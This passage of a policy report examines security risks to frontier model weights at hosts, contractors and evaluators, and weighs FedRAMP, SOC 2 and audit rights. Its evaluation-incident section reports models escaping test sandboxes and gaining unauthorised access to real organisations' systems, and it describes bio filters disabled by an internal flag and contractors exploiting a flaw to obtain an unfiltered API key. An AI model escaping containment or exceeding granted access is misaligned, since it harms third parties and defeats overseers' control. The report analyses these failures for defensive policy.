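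Of these cases, this one most resembles the theft that a deployment condition is meant to prevent. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standard to stop criminal groups, and here a criminal group had reached weights at an inference provider. But because Fireworks deals in open models, the weights were probably customers' own versions of models that anyone can download. Losing them could hurt the customers without giving the thieves a dangerous new ability.

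The group may not have wanted weights. Fireworks described the attack as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google's security researchers, who saw some victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. A criminal can sell a stolen login immediately, but the buyer of a stolen frontier model would need expensive hardware to run it. If criminals prefer access because it pays better, the small number of known attempts to steal weights is poor evidence that hosts guard them well.

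Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder first got credentials, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), so outsiders cannot be sure that an audit would have prevented the breach. Fireworks responded by withdrawing high-level privileges that accounts did not need, tightening network routes and restricting access to its storage, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). An assessor would normally look for excess privileges, because they determine how far a thief can get with one stolen credential. An audit might therefore have kept the intruder away from the weights even if it had not stopped the break-in.

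In October, a month before Fireworks revised its account, a developer that relied on its host's word would have had no reason to think its model was affected. Under the model clause, the breach would have ended the assessor's approval and given the developer 30 days to move its model, whatever Fireworks then believed the intruder had reached.

The second breach came through an outside cloud provider where Fireworks kept its research and development machines. The provider had its own security incident on October 23. The next day an intruder used the provider to get into those machines and run an unauthorised job, exposing more customer data. A source told Claims Journal that the breach involved tens of thousands of files.

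An assessor at Fireworks could have found that its development machines held customers' data and depended on the provider's security. Only an inspection of the provider could have found the provider's own weakness. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require that inspection, but the model clause would require it only if the provider's machines held the weights.

### Contractors without filters

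Anthropic's largest known lapse involving third parties concerned its safety classifiers, not model weights. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic from data-labelling vendors' workers from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

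The vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic found that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the attackers covered by its lower weapons threshold. It acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers.

The missing filters were Anthropic's own mistake. The contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off blocking and logging. An auditor who visited every vendor would probably have noticed the weak vetting but could have missed the flag. The simplest way to find the gap was to send a forbidden question through a contractor's account and see whether the system blocked it. That would have tested the connection between Anthropic and its vendors, which neither side's security review necessarily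 covers.

Anthropic later had a Claude model check everything the contractors and its own staff had typed on these platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Having found this gap, it also thinks similar ones are more likely to exist.

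This episode weakens the case for relying on a developer's written argument. Anthropic's February Risk Report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and outside readers had no way to know about the omission. A reviewer could have checked every step of the report's argument and still missed the 50,000 people it left out. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

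In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a smaller incident on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not take weights or customer data, or get into Anthropic's core networks.

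thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the key for biological weapons and worries more about distillation. A deployment condition that protected only the weights would not prevent that. Whether an audit would have caught the flaw depends on where it was, which the published accounts do not make clear. A hired team working from a contractor's account would have had a reasonable chance of finding it.

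Extending the model clause to everyone who can use an unfiltered model would cover tens of thousands of people at many vendors. It would probably be better to have a separate rule that requires the developer to apply its filters to contractors by default and to pay outsiders to test those filters. On this evidence, contractors have so far been a bigger source of unfiltered model use than of threats to the weights.

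### Leaks between customers of the same cloud

The best evidence about ordinary hosts comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates neoclouds, or specialist AI clouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers rented machines as a customer would, then looked for security flaws that were already public, in some cases for more than three years.

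At some providers, the testers could see information about other customers on the same infrastructure or read their data. In the worst case, they could run commands on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using a second account of their own. That provider's cluster ran software more than two years out of date. At another provider, a badly configured monitoring system let them read the logs of every customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

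An outside test found these faults, so an outside audit would have caught them too. An audit need not be expensive. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that takes a few minutes to check a machine's software against the oldest safe versions. Its full tests take days and include interviews with providers and their customers, which help reveal bad design as well as old software.

The providers repaired the faults at very different speeds. One fixed the most sensitive leak within a week, while the provider whose customers could have taken over each other's machines needed repeated reminders over a few months. SemiAnalysis got written confirmation of each fix or checked the fix itself within the 90 days it allows. Under the model clause's repair deadlines, the slowest host would probably have lost the right to host the model.

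These results do not apply directly to Claude or GPT. Nanos and colleagues say that frontier developers rent whole machines, insist on strict access rules and usually give the cloud company only read-only access to its own systems. These terms remove much of the risk from neighbouring customers, but not the risk from firmware flaws. The article describes the worst cases without saying how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so a failure rate can't be calculated from it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rent from neoclouds, and a developer that needs capacity quickly may have to choose among companies like these.

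The larger clouds also had lapses. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed four basic version checks, all of which an unnamed, lower-rated provider failed, but the testers found an Nvidia driver below the minimum safe version in other Azure environments. The testers rented standard clusters, which may differ from the machines that run Claude.

Microsoft had a far more serious failure in 2023, when a group linked to China stole a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials and read senior US officials' email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had not found out how the group got it. An auditor who asked how often Microsoft replaced such keys could have found the weakness. Microsoft might still have passed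 a condition tied to Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excluded many state attackers, but a condition for more dangerous models should be strict enough to fail a company with this weakness.

Some of the damage from the Fireworks breach depended on what its customers had given it. Uber, the coding company Cursor and the software company Notion all traced incidents to Fireworks, although David cautions that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three.

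- Uber had built a storage area for the vendor. An attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off.
- Cursor had issued a key that opened a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained further credentials, and someone used them to distribute a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for about 11 hours.
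- Notion had sent transcripts of customers' conversations. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the share of affected workspaces below 1%.

An audit of Fireworks would not have revealed that Cursor's own records were full of credentials. A developer faces the same problem when it gives a host or contractor credentials that allow more access than the job requires. Someone also has to check the developer's side, including which of its systems will accept the supplier's credentials.

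Other suppliers hold much less that a thief of model weights would want. A breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, exposed limited data about some users of OpenAI's services, but OpenAI said it exposed no chats, passwords or API keys. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that a breach at the data vendor Mercor exposed training data for OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaked training data might help a competitor, but it does not give anyone a working model. Fully auditing every vendor of this kind would be a costly way to protect weights, because these vendors don't hold any.

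### Tests that reached real organisations

Evaluators often test models with the usual safeguards removed. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, and then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems.

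Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the models connected. Neither company noticed, nor did the two affected organisations that Anthropic was initially able to reach. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have exposed the problem sooner. An assessor who tried to reach an outside website from inside the test environment would very probably have found the open connection. But the assessor would have had to test the environments actually in use, because a visit to Irregular's offices or a review of its written procedures could easily have missed it.

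The office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US Congress, pressed Anthropic to confirm that these were the only incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. It dated from January 2026, occurred in an environment built by the same evaluator, and was in a set of runs that Anthropic's earlier search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records from many kinds of testing and training and found no others of similar severity. Even so, the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

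Some incidents of this kind happen without a mistake in the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An audit that looked only for open connections would have passed the environment. The assessor would also have had to check whether anyone could stop the model in time.

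Most of the fault in OpenAI's case was its own. Its models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI's agents also breached code running on Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the gap was in a customer's code and that Modal's platform was not at fault.

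An audit of Modal would not normally cover its customers' code. An audit of Hugging Face might have helped more, because Nanos and colleagues say it lacked a rule that would have blocked programs with excessive privileges from running. Still, the most useful inspection would have been at OpenAI, where, by the same account, agents first reached the internet in May and OpenAI did not discover it until July. The model clause covers a developer's own sites, but it tests whether an intruder can get the weights out. An assessor would need a different test for whether a model can get out and attack others.

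### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It soon restarted internal ones with better monitoring and stronger isolation. Outside evaluations of unreleased models stayed paused for longer. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, the company said they had resumed after it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The main ones are these:

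- Run tests in an isolated environment, without internet access by default, and verify the settings before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the model can complete the task without leaving the environment.
- Tell the model which systems and actions are within bounds.
- Monitor each run continuously and end it if the model goes outside them.

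This is the closest precedent for a deployment condition. Anthropic withheld access from a group of third parties, decided what practices to require of them, and restored access only once those were in place. A later Anthropic post describes the practices more firmly, as requirements partners "must meet" before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. The interruption lasted less than six weeks, though pausing tests costs much less than taking a model off a host that serves paying customers.

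The precedent does not include independent verification. The practices require a check before every evaluation, but the evaluator carries it out, and Anthropic has not said that anyone outside the two companies inspects the environment before the tests begin. Because the original fault was an honest mistake, Irregular could have sincerely promised in January to keep its test environments sealed and still left one open. An outside assessor would be less likely to share the two companies' assumption about how the environment was set up.

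METR's investigation is independent, but it began after the incidents. METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The results could show which checks would have worked, but testing resumed without any evaluator having to wait for them.

Anthropic's account of its earlier security work also supports the argument that developers look hardest at their own systems. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide push that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that the push missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

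### How much a clean record would prove

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights through a host. That is mildly reassuring, but even a record with no thefts would not prove much yet, because few companies have hosted such models for long. Suppose five developers had each used four hosts for two years, or 40 host-years in total. The table shows the chance that nobody would have discovered a theft in that time, assuming the risks are independent.

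| True chance of theft per host per year | If every theft comes to light | If only half come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 82% |
| 4% | 20% | 45% |

If every host carried a 4% risk of theft and half of all thefts stayed secret, a record with no known thefts would be unsurprising. A developer could not safely conclude from such a record that the risk at its hosts was closer to 1%. The record is even less useful for judging a single host, which might have only two or three years of relevant history.

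Hosts' failures are also less likely than developers' to become public. Anthropic disclosed its contractors' missing filters in a Risk Report, but cloud companies have no comparable obligation to tell the public about a weakness that no one is known to have exploited. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, found that the existing system for discovering, disclosing and fixing flaws in cloud infrastructure is inadequate for AI. One provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about a fault that had let a customer see other customers' machines, but SemiAnalysis kept the sentence.

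The evidence therefore supports opponents' point that nobody has shown that hosts are currently a likely route for stealing a frontier model, but it is a much weaker argument for skipping inspections. SemiAnalysis found large differences between hosts in four months using publicly known flaws. A developer that waited for thefts to reveal the same differences might wait many years and lose its own weights.

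## Whether FedRAMP-style certification shows the security that matters

Certificates are the easiest outside evidence to get about a host's security, because the large cloud companies already hold several. Of the common certification schemes, FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services, is the most demanding. Authorisation at its highest level is good evidence that a host runs ordinary security controls, but much weaker evidence that the host could stop someone from stealing a model's weights, particularly someone who works there.

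### How a cloud service gets its authorisation

The government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to vet the same service. FedRAMP (2026) sets out most of the process in its current rules, and it has five main steps:

1. The provider chooses a level. There used to be three (Low, Moderate and High), depending on how much harm a breach of the government's data would do. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records their replacement by lettered classes. Low is now Class B, Moderate is Class C and High is Class D, with an entry-level Class A below them.
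2. The provider puts in place the security controls for that level, which come from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* counts 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High.
3. The provider hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessment must be no more than three months old when the provider applies.
4. On the traditional route, a federal agency reviews the evidence and signs a letter authorising its own use of the service, and FedRAMP then reviews the evidence too. A newer route needs no agency sponsor.
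5. The provider keeps reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the new rules require quarterly reports and notice of some security incidents within as little as 15 minutes. An assessor also returns every year.

Many of the controls leave details for the provider to specify, following FedRAMP's guidance. Control IA-3, for example, requires a provider to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, but leaves open which devices. Two hosts can therefore meet the same control while protecting different things.

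### A redesign halfway through

FedRAMP is moving providers to a new scheme, called 20x, that relies more on automated checks and less on long written descriptions. A Class C provider must have at least two automated ways of checking each security indicator, and a Class D provider at least four. Automated checks help catch changes that a host makes between yearly audits. But Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, another law firm's summary, notes that providers will largely define and justify their own security methods. A reader would have to study those methods to know what a host had shown.

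The new scheme can be fast. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions in its Moderate pilot, which was open to AI services it had prioritised, and granted the first authorisations three and a half months after the pilot began (FedRAMP 2026). Under the timetable for other providers in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), applications for Classes A to C opened in August 2026, the new rules bind all providers from January 1, 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the old scheme after June 11, 2027. Crowell & Moring expect the old authorisations to end by the close of 2028.

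Class D, which matters most for model weights, is the furthest behind. FedRAMP plans to start the Class D pilot in the last three months of 2026, so a host that wants a High authorisation today still has to use the old route.

A safety framework that names a certificate can become outdated when the certification program changes. RAND listed FedRAMP High among its SL4 measures in 2024, and within two years FedRAMP had retired that label. A framework that had copied RAND's wording would now need an amendment, or someone would have to decide whether a 20x Class D certificate is equivalent.

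### What the boundary leaves out

Claude's three largest hosts all have a FedRAMP High authorisation for some of their systems. In 2025 Anthropic announced that federal agencies could use Claude for High-level work through Google's Vertex AI service and Amazon's government cloud. Microsoft already offered OpenAI's models in a government cloud at the same level. But an authorisation covers only a particular service within a defined boundary, and much of what a deployment condition is meant to protect lies outside that boundary.

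FedRAMP only partly covers model weights. It exists to protect federal data, and the security level it requires depends on how much harm losing that data would do. A chatbot that handles routine agency paperwork could therefore qualify at Moderate even if a thief could use its weights to help build a weapon. Weights inside the boundary get the same protection as everything else there, but nobody has assessed whether that is enough for the weights.

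The High authorisation does not benefit copies of a model in other regions. Suppose a developer runs one model in a government cloud and in ten commercial regions abroad. The authorisation covers only one of the eleven sites, and a thief could steal the model from any of them. The developer could limit a dangerous model to authorised regions, but it would lose much of the capacity and most of the foreign locations it uses cloud hosts for.

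FedRAMP also doesn't account for theft by the provider's own management. The High list includes background screening, separation of duties and monitoring of privileged users, which make theft harder for a technician. But the provider runs these controls itself, and its executives can overrule the people who operate them. Relying on management's honesty is reasonable when the customer is a government agency that can call on investigators and prosecutors, but a developer whose host builds a competing model is in a weaker position.

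Certification can overlook even the provider's ordinary staff. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to maintain sensitive government systems, including GCC High, a suite of office software authorised at the High level. It found that they had also supported GCC, a cheaper version. The security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers, and a Justice employee said that officials learned of the practice from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft says it told the department before 2020, and has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. An auditor checking the security of model weights would want to start with who can reach the machines, and the plan for this authorised service was incomplete on that point.

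FedRAMP covers chip vendors only indirectly. A cloud provider at the High level must assess its suppliers, check that components are genuine and guard against tampering. The assessor tests whether the provider does these things but does not inspect the chip designer's firmware. Data-labelling contractors usually work for the developer, so the host's authorisation does not cover them.

### Attacker by attacker

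RAND treats certificates as parts of a longer list of security measures. Its SL4 benchmark calls for FedRAMP High. Its SL3 benchmark calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for companies that handle sensitive government information, and eventually those in the top level of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors. The table compares FedRAMP's High list with the attackers RAND had in mind. The last column is a judgement based on the published lists.

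| Attacker | RAND level | What FedRAMP High requires | Main gap for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group breaking in from outside | SL3 | Penetration tests, red-team exercises, repair of known flaws, measures to prevent data leaving | No requirement that an elite team try to steal the weights |
| Technician or administrator at the host | SL3 | Screening, separation of duties, monitoring of privileged users | No rule that two people must approve sensitive operations |
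| Industrial spies with an executive's help | SL3, if the host's staff are in scope | The same controls, run by the executive's own company | Nobody outside the host has to approve access |
| State-backed group in a standard operation | SL4 | Tamper protection and checks on components | No hardware limit on outgoing data and no audit of hardware source code |

A host that actually operates all 410 controls probably meets most of SL2 and is partway to SL3 against outsiders. It falls short against insiders because RAND's SL3 benchmark requires authorised staff to use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. FedRAMP has no equivalent requirement, since agencies' files are meant to be copied and moved.

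The gap is wider at SL4, where RAND wants hardware that limits how fast data can leave, specialised hardware on every external connection and a delay for human review. FedRAMP had authorised Microsoft's GCC, the service involved in the 2023 theft of US officials' email, but one breach does not show how often authorised services fail.

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are even weaker evidence. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American accountants' professional body. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report how they worked over several months. The company describes its own system and chooses most of the controls. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has an organised way of managing security risks. The company again decides which controls apply, though it must justify leaving any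 out.

Both usually involve sensible measures against amateurs and opportunistic criminals, the attackers at SL1 and SL2. Neither requires a company to name a crime syndicate, an employee or a foreign state as an attacker it must stop, so a host could earn both without planning for SL3. FedRAMP's rules suggest the difference in rigour, since a SOC 2 Type II report from the past year satisfies the requirement for an outside assessment at Class A but not at any higher class.

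### Five years with Microsoft's government cloud

The comparison so far assumes that a certified host does what its documents describe. The best-documented test of that assumption is FedRAMP's review of GCC High, which ProPublica reconstructed from internal memos, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

The review began in April 2020, after the Justice Department had authorised the product for its own use. FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams, but that Microsoft's never had enough detail. FedRAMP's interim director ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions.

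A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team got through only two of the product's many services and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it repaired them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, mainly because several agencies already depended on it, and included a cover report warning of unknown risks.

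Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where it could, and it calls such repeated exchanges normal for a rigorous review of a very large cloud. Its liaison with FedRAMP complained that there was no standard for the diagrams. GCC High is office software, so the case is poor evidence about the security of the machines that run AI models.

The Microsoft case is better evidence of what happens when the government starts using a service before its security review is finished. FedRAMP's reviewers did their job well, and one of them told the Justice Department that each time they had seen inside a "black box" they had found an issue. But by then, refusing certification would have hurt the government more than it hurt Microsoft. A deployment condition avoids this problem if the assessor reports before the host gets any weights. The model clause set out earlier,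 however, gives sites that already run a covered model a six-month exception, and a host that served a large share of a developer's customers could expect the same leniency that Microsoft got.

FedRAMP also has less capacity for close review than it used to have. ProPublica reports that it has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while issuing authorisations at a record pace. The agency that houses it says the programme has stronger oversight than in 2020. It also says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. A developer that treated an authorisation as proof of adequate security would therefore be relying on a judgement that, according to the agency, FedRAMP does not make. The developer might also be unable to make that judgement itself, because it is not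 an agency and Microsoft's full security package is available to agencies' chief information officers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The firms that assess cloud services for FedRAMP are supposed to be independent, but ProPublica has reported that the companies they assess hire and pay them. A former reviewer said that in 2020 two firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP they could hardly get the information they needed to assess GCC High properly. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts privately if they did not want to put them in a report their client would read.

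Kratos recommended the product but denies that it would ever approve something it could not fully vet. It does not consider its discussions with FedRAMP a back channel. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective plan for not pushing Microsoft harder. The government maintains that paid assessors have no inherent conflict of interest if they meet professional standards.

The allegations against Delve are more serious but unproven. Delve is a start-up that sells help with SOC 2 and similar certificates, and The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT, reports that it had quickly reached a valuation of $300 million. *Delve*, an anonymous article by a former client (DeepDelver, 2026), accuses the company of inventing evidence and writing the conclusions that audit firms with little real presence in the United States then signed. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says the accusation rests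 partly on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, and that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package of certificates.

*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) draws wider lessons about the gap between a report and a vendor's real systems. Chio runs a company in a business related to compliance, and Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so both have a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the Delve case shows why a developer should ask who signed a host's SOC 2 report and what tests they ran. FedRAMP now asks Class A applicants for the complete report and verified records of the audit engagement, and it would be sensible for anyone else who relies on a SOC 2 report to ask for the same.

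Neither case reveals how common bad audits are. The best evidence on that, and on what would help, comes from a different industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, they made several changes together:

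- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. So of every 100 factories, 93 passed, and at least 52 of those (56%) were over the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

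These figures don't carry over to cloud security, because Gujarat's auditors worked in a market notorious for cheap, false reports, and large American assessors have more reputation to lose. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. But it does show that auditing can fail almost completely when the audited company picks the auditor, and that a fairly cheap redesign can fix much of the problem.

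Developers could copy most of that design. They could pay into a common fund, have an independent body assign an assessor to each host, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The repeated measurement is the hardest part to copy, because an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the two numbers, but two good teams may honestly disagree about whether a cloud is secure. The model clause requires a team to try to steal a dummy file, which comes closer to a measurement because the team either gets the file out or does not.

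### What certificates do well

Defenders of certification can fairly say that its critics compare it with an ideal audit that few hosts have had. A common minimum standard is useful. SemiAnalysis found AI clouds running software more than two years out of date, and FedRAMP requires hosts to scan for flaws and fix them even at its lowest traditional level. A developer that used only hosts with at least a Moderate authorisation would probably avoid some of the least secure ones.

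Certification also lets many customers share one assessment, which was FedRAMP's founding idea ("do once, use many times"). No developer would want to repeat 410 checks that someone else had recently made. Microsoft also gave FedRAMP 18 technical sessions, probably more than most commercial customers could get.

The strongest point in favour of certification is that companies and people who lie to the government about security risk legal action. In 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that misrepresent their security. ProPublica also reports that in December 2025 the department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. Prosecutors say she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and told others to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not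 guilty. The department has not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

Few private contracts carry a threat like that, but the threat applies to what a provider tells the government about the service it sells to the government. A false statement to a developer about a commercial region could lead to a lawsuit, but probably not to a False Claims Act case. Prosecution also does little to protect against a provider that honestly reports weak controls or leaves a question unanswered for five years.

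These advantages justify using a certificate to shorten an inspection, but not to replace the parts that concern the weights. RAND warned when it published its own benchmarks that a rigid framework can shift attention from an organisation's particular needs to a predefined list.

### Standards written for model weights

Several groups are trying to write a list of controls that does fit. NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of controls to particular uses. Its plan for AI covers model weights, among other components, and includes a set of controls for AI developers. The overlays would be guidance rather than a certificate, and NIST says companies may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like. The overlay for predictive AI was still an annotated outline in January. In it, NIST (2026) assumed that the system needs only Moderate protection, which suits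 a bank's fraud detector better than a model that could help make weapons.

Mitch and colleagues outline an extension of FedRAMP that would authorise AI developers for federal use, with outside audits and regular scans. They rate the security it would achieve as "medium", because developers could decline to take part if the rules were too strict. RAND's separate list of controls for model weights begins with encryption and role-based access, which any SL2 host should already have.

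The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. It is meant to build on the Pentagon's requirements for clouds that hold secret data, which incorporate FedRAMP High, and it specifies details that those requirements leave open, with AI systems in mind. The table compares some of its additions with FedRAMP's High list.

| NIST control | On FedRAMP's High list? | What the SL5 draft requires |
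|---|---|---|
| Dual authorisation | No | Two people approve operations on weights, at least one with the highest clearance |
| Limits on unescorted access | No | Only people with the highest clearance enter alone-access areas, and always in pairs |
| Interlocking entrance doors | No | At every entrance and exit of a protected area |
| Approved software only | Yes | Only tested and signed code can reach the weights, with no interactive programming |
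| Device authentication | Yes | AI chips prove their identity before they exchange data |

The last two rows show that even a control on both lists can leave large gaps that certification doesn't show. A FedRAMP High host must already authenticate devices, but it might reasonably apply this requirement only to laptops and servers and never consider whether AI chips can authenticate each other.

The draft is far from a standard that a host could pass or fail. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and hardware. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand attacks by a top state.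 Nevo has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5, which would bring in some government help.

The draft is also unsuitable for a deployment condition as it stands, for two reasons. It describes an isolated network for training and internal use, so it includes no design for a host that serves the public. It also adapts the government's rules for secure rooms by letting the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, accredit the building, which an official does under the government's rules. An outsider would have to take over accreditation before the standard could satisfy a condition that requires independent verification.

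The people involved could make those changes. The SL5 Task Force includes data-centre operators and chip providers as well as developers. The draft's acknowledgements include the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, a specialist AI cloud. Hosts that help write a standard are more likely to accept it.

Without waiting for SL5, a developer could take a host's current FedRAMP package as the base and write a short supplement for SL3. The supplement might require two-person approval for any full copy of the weights, a cap on outgoing data at every site, a list of everyone who can touch the machines, and the attempted theft described in the model clause. An assessor would then check a few demanding requirements at each site instead of 410 general ones, though the host would still have to let the assessor in.

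## Whether a developer can obtain audit rights over a cloud provider

An assessor can enter a host's data centre only if the host agrees or the law requires the host to allow it. European banks must now get that agreement from the cloud providers they depend on most, and the largest providers have written contracts that include it. No law requires AI developers to do the same, though the biggest developers probably spend more with these providers than any bank does. A large developer could probably negotiate an inspection right in a new contract, but more easily for a shared independent assessor than for its own staff.

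### What the clause has to settle

A sentence saying that the customer "may audit" the host is worth little by itself. To protect model weights, the contract has to settle at least these points:

- which buildings, networks and staff the inspector may examine, including the administrator accounts that control the developer's machines
- how much notice the host gets, since a month's warning lets it update old software before the visit
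- who inspects, and whether the host can veto them
- whether the inspector may read door records and access logs, open machines and try to break in
- whether the right extends to the host's own suppliers, such as the cloud provider through which an intruder reached Fireworks AI's development machines
- how quickly the host must repair what the inspector finds
- whether the developer can leave without penalty if the host fails, and how long the host must keep the service running while it moves

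The last two points determine whether an inspection changes anything. A developer that finds a serious fault can do little except complain if it has no right to a repair and owes the host years of payments.

### What ordinary customers get

In its standard agreement, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes a modest promise to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures designed to help you secure" customers' content against loss or disclosure. Customers check this mainly by reading SOC reports and ISO certificates, which they can download from AWS's online portal after accepting its terms. A data-processing clause collected by Law Insider, a library of contract wording, entitles the customer to a copy of the audit report if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement.

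AWS issues a SOC 2 report every six months and takes about six weeks to prepare it, so just before a new one appears, the latest evidence a customer can read is about seven and a half months old.

European privacy law goes further by requiring companies that process personal data for others to allow inspections. Under AWS's standard data-processing terms, the customer exercises that right by instructing AWS to commission its usual outside audit. If the customer asks for something else and AWS declines, the customer may end the contract. Microsoft and Google give customers more room to conduct their own audits, once the two sides have agreed on scope, timing and cost. But these rights exist to protect personal data, and a developer would struggle to apply them to model weights.

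Cloud providers write stronger terms for customers with particular legal needs. The three largest all offer banks a financial-services addendum that gives audit rights to the bank and its regulator. AWS's terms for its European Sovereign Cloud commit it to challenging government demands for customers' content when those demands conflict with EU law. Amazon also sets written minimum security requirements for AWS's professional-services suppliers, so it has little ground to object in principle if a customer sets such requirements for AWS.

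Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with their cloud hosts are mostly secret. The details disclosed by SemiAnalysis and Anthropic do not show whether a developer may send in an inspector. Anthropic's share offering may not reveal this either, because US securities rules let companies redact competitively sensitive terms from the contracts they file.

### What European banks must obtain

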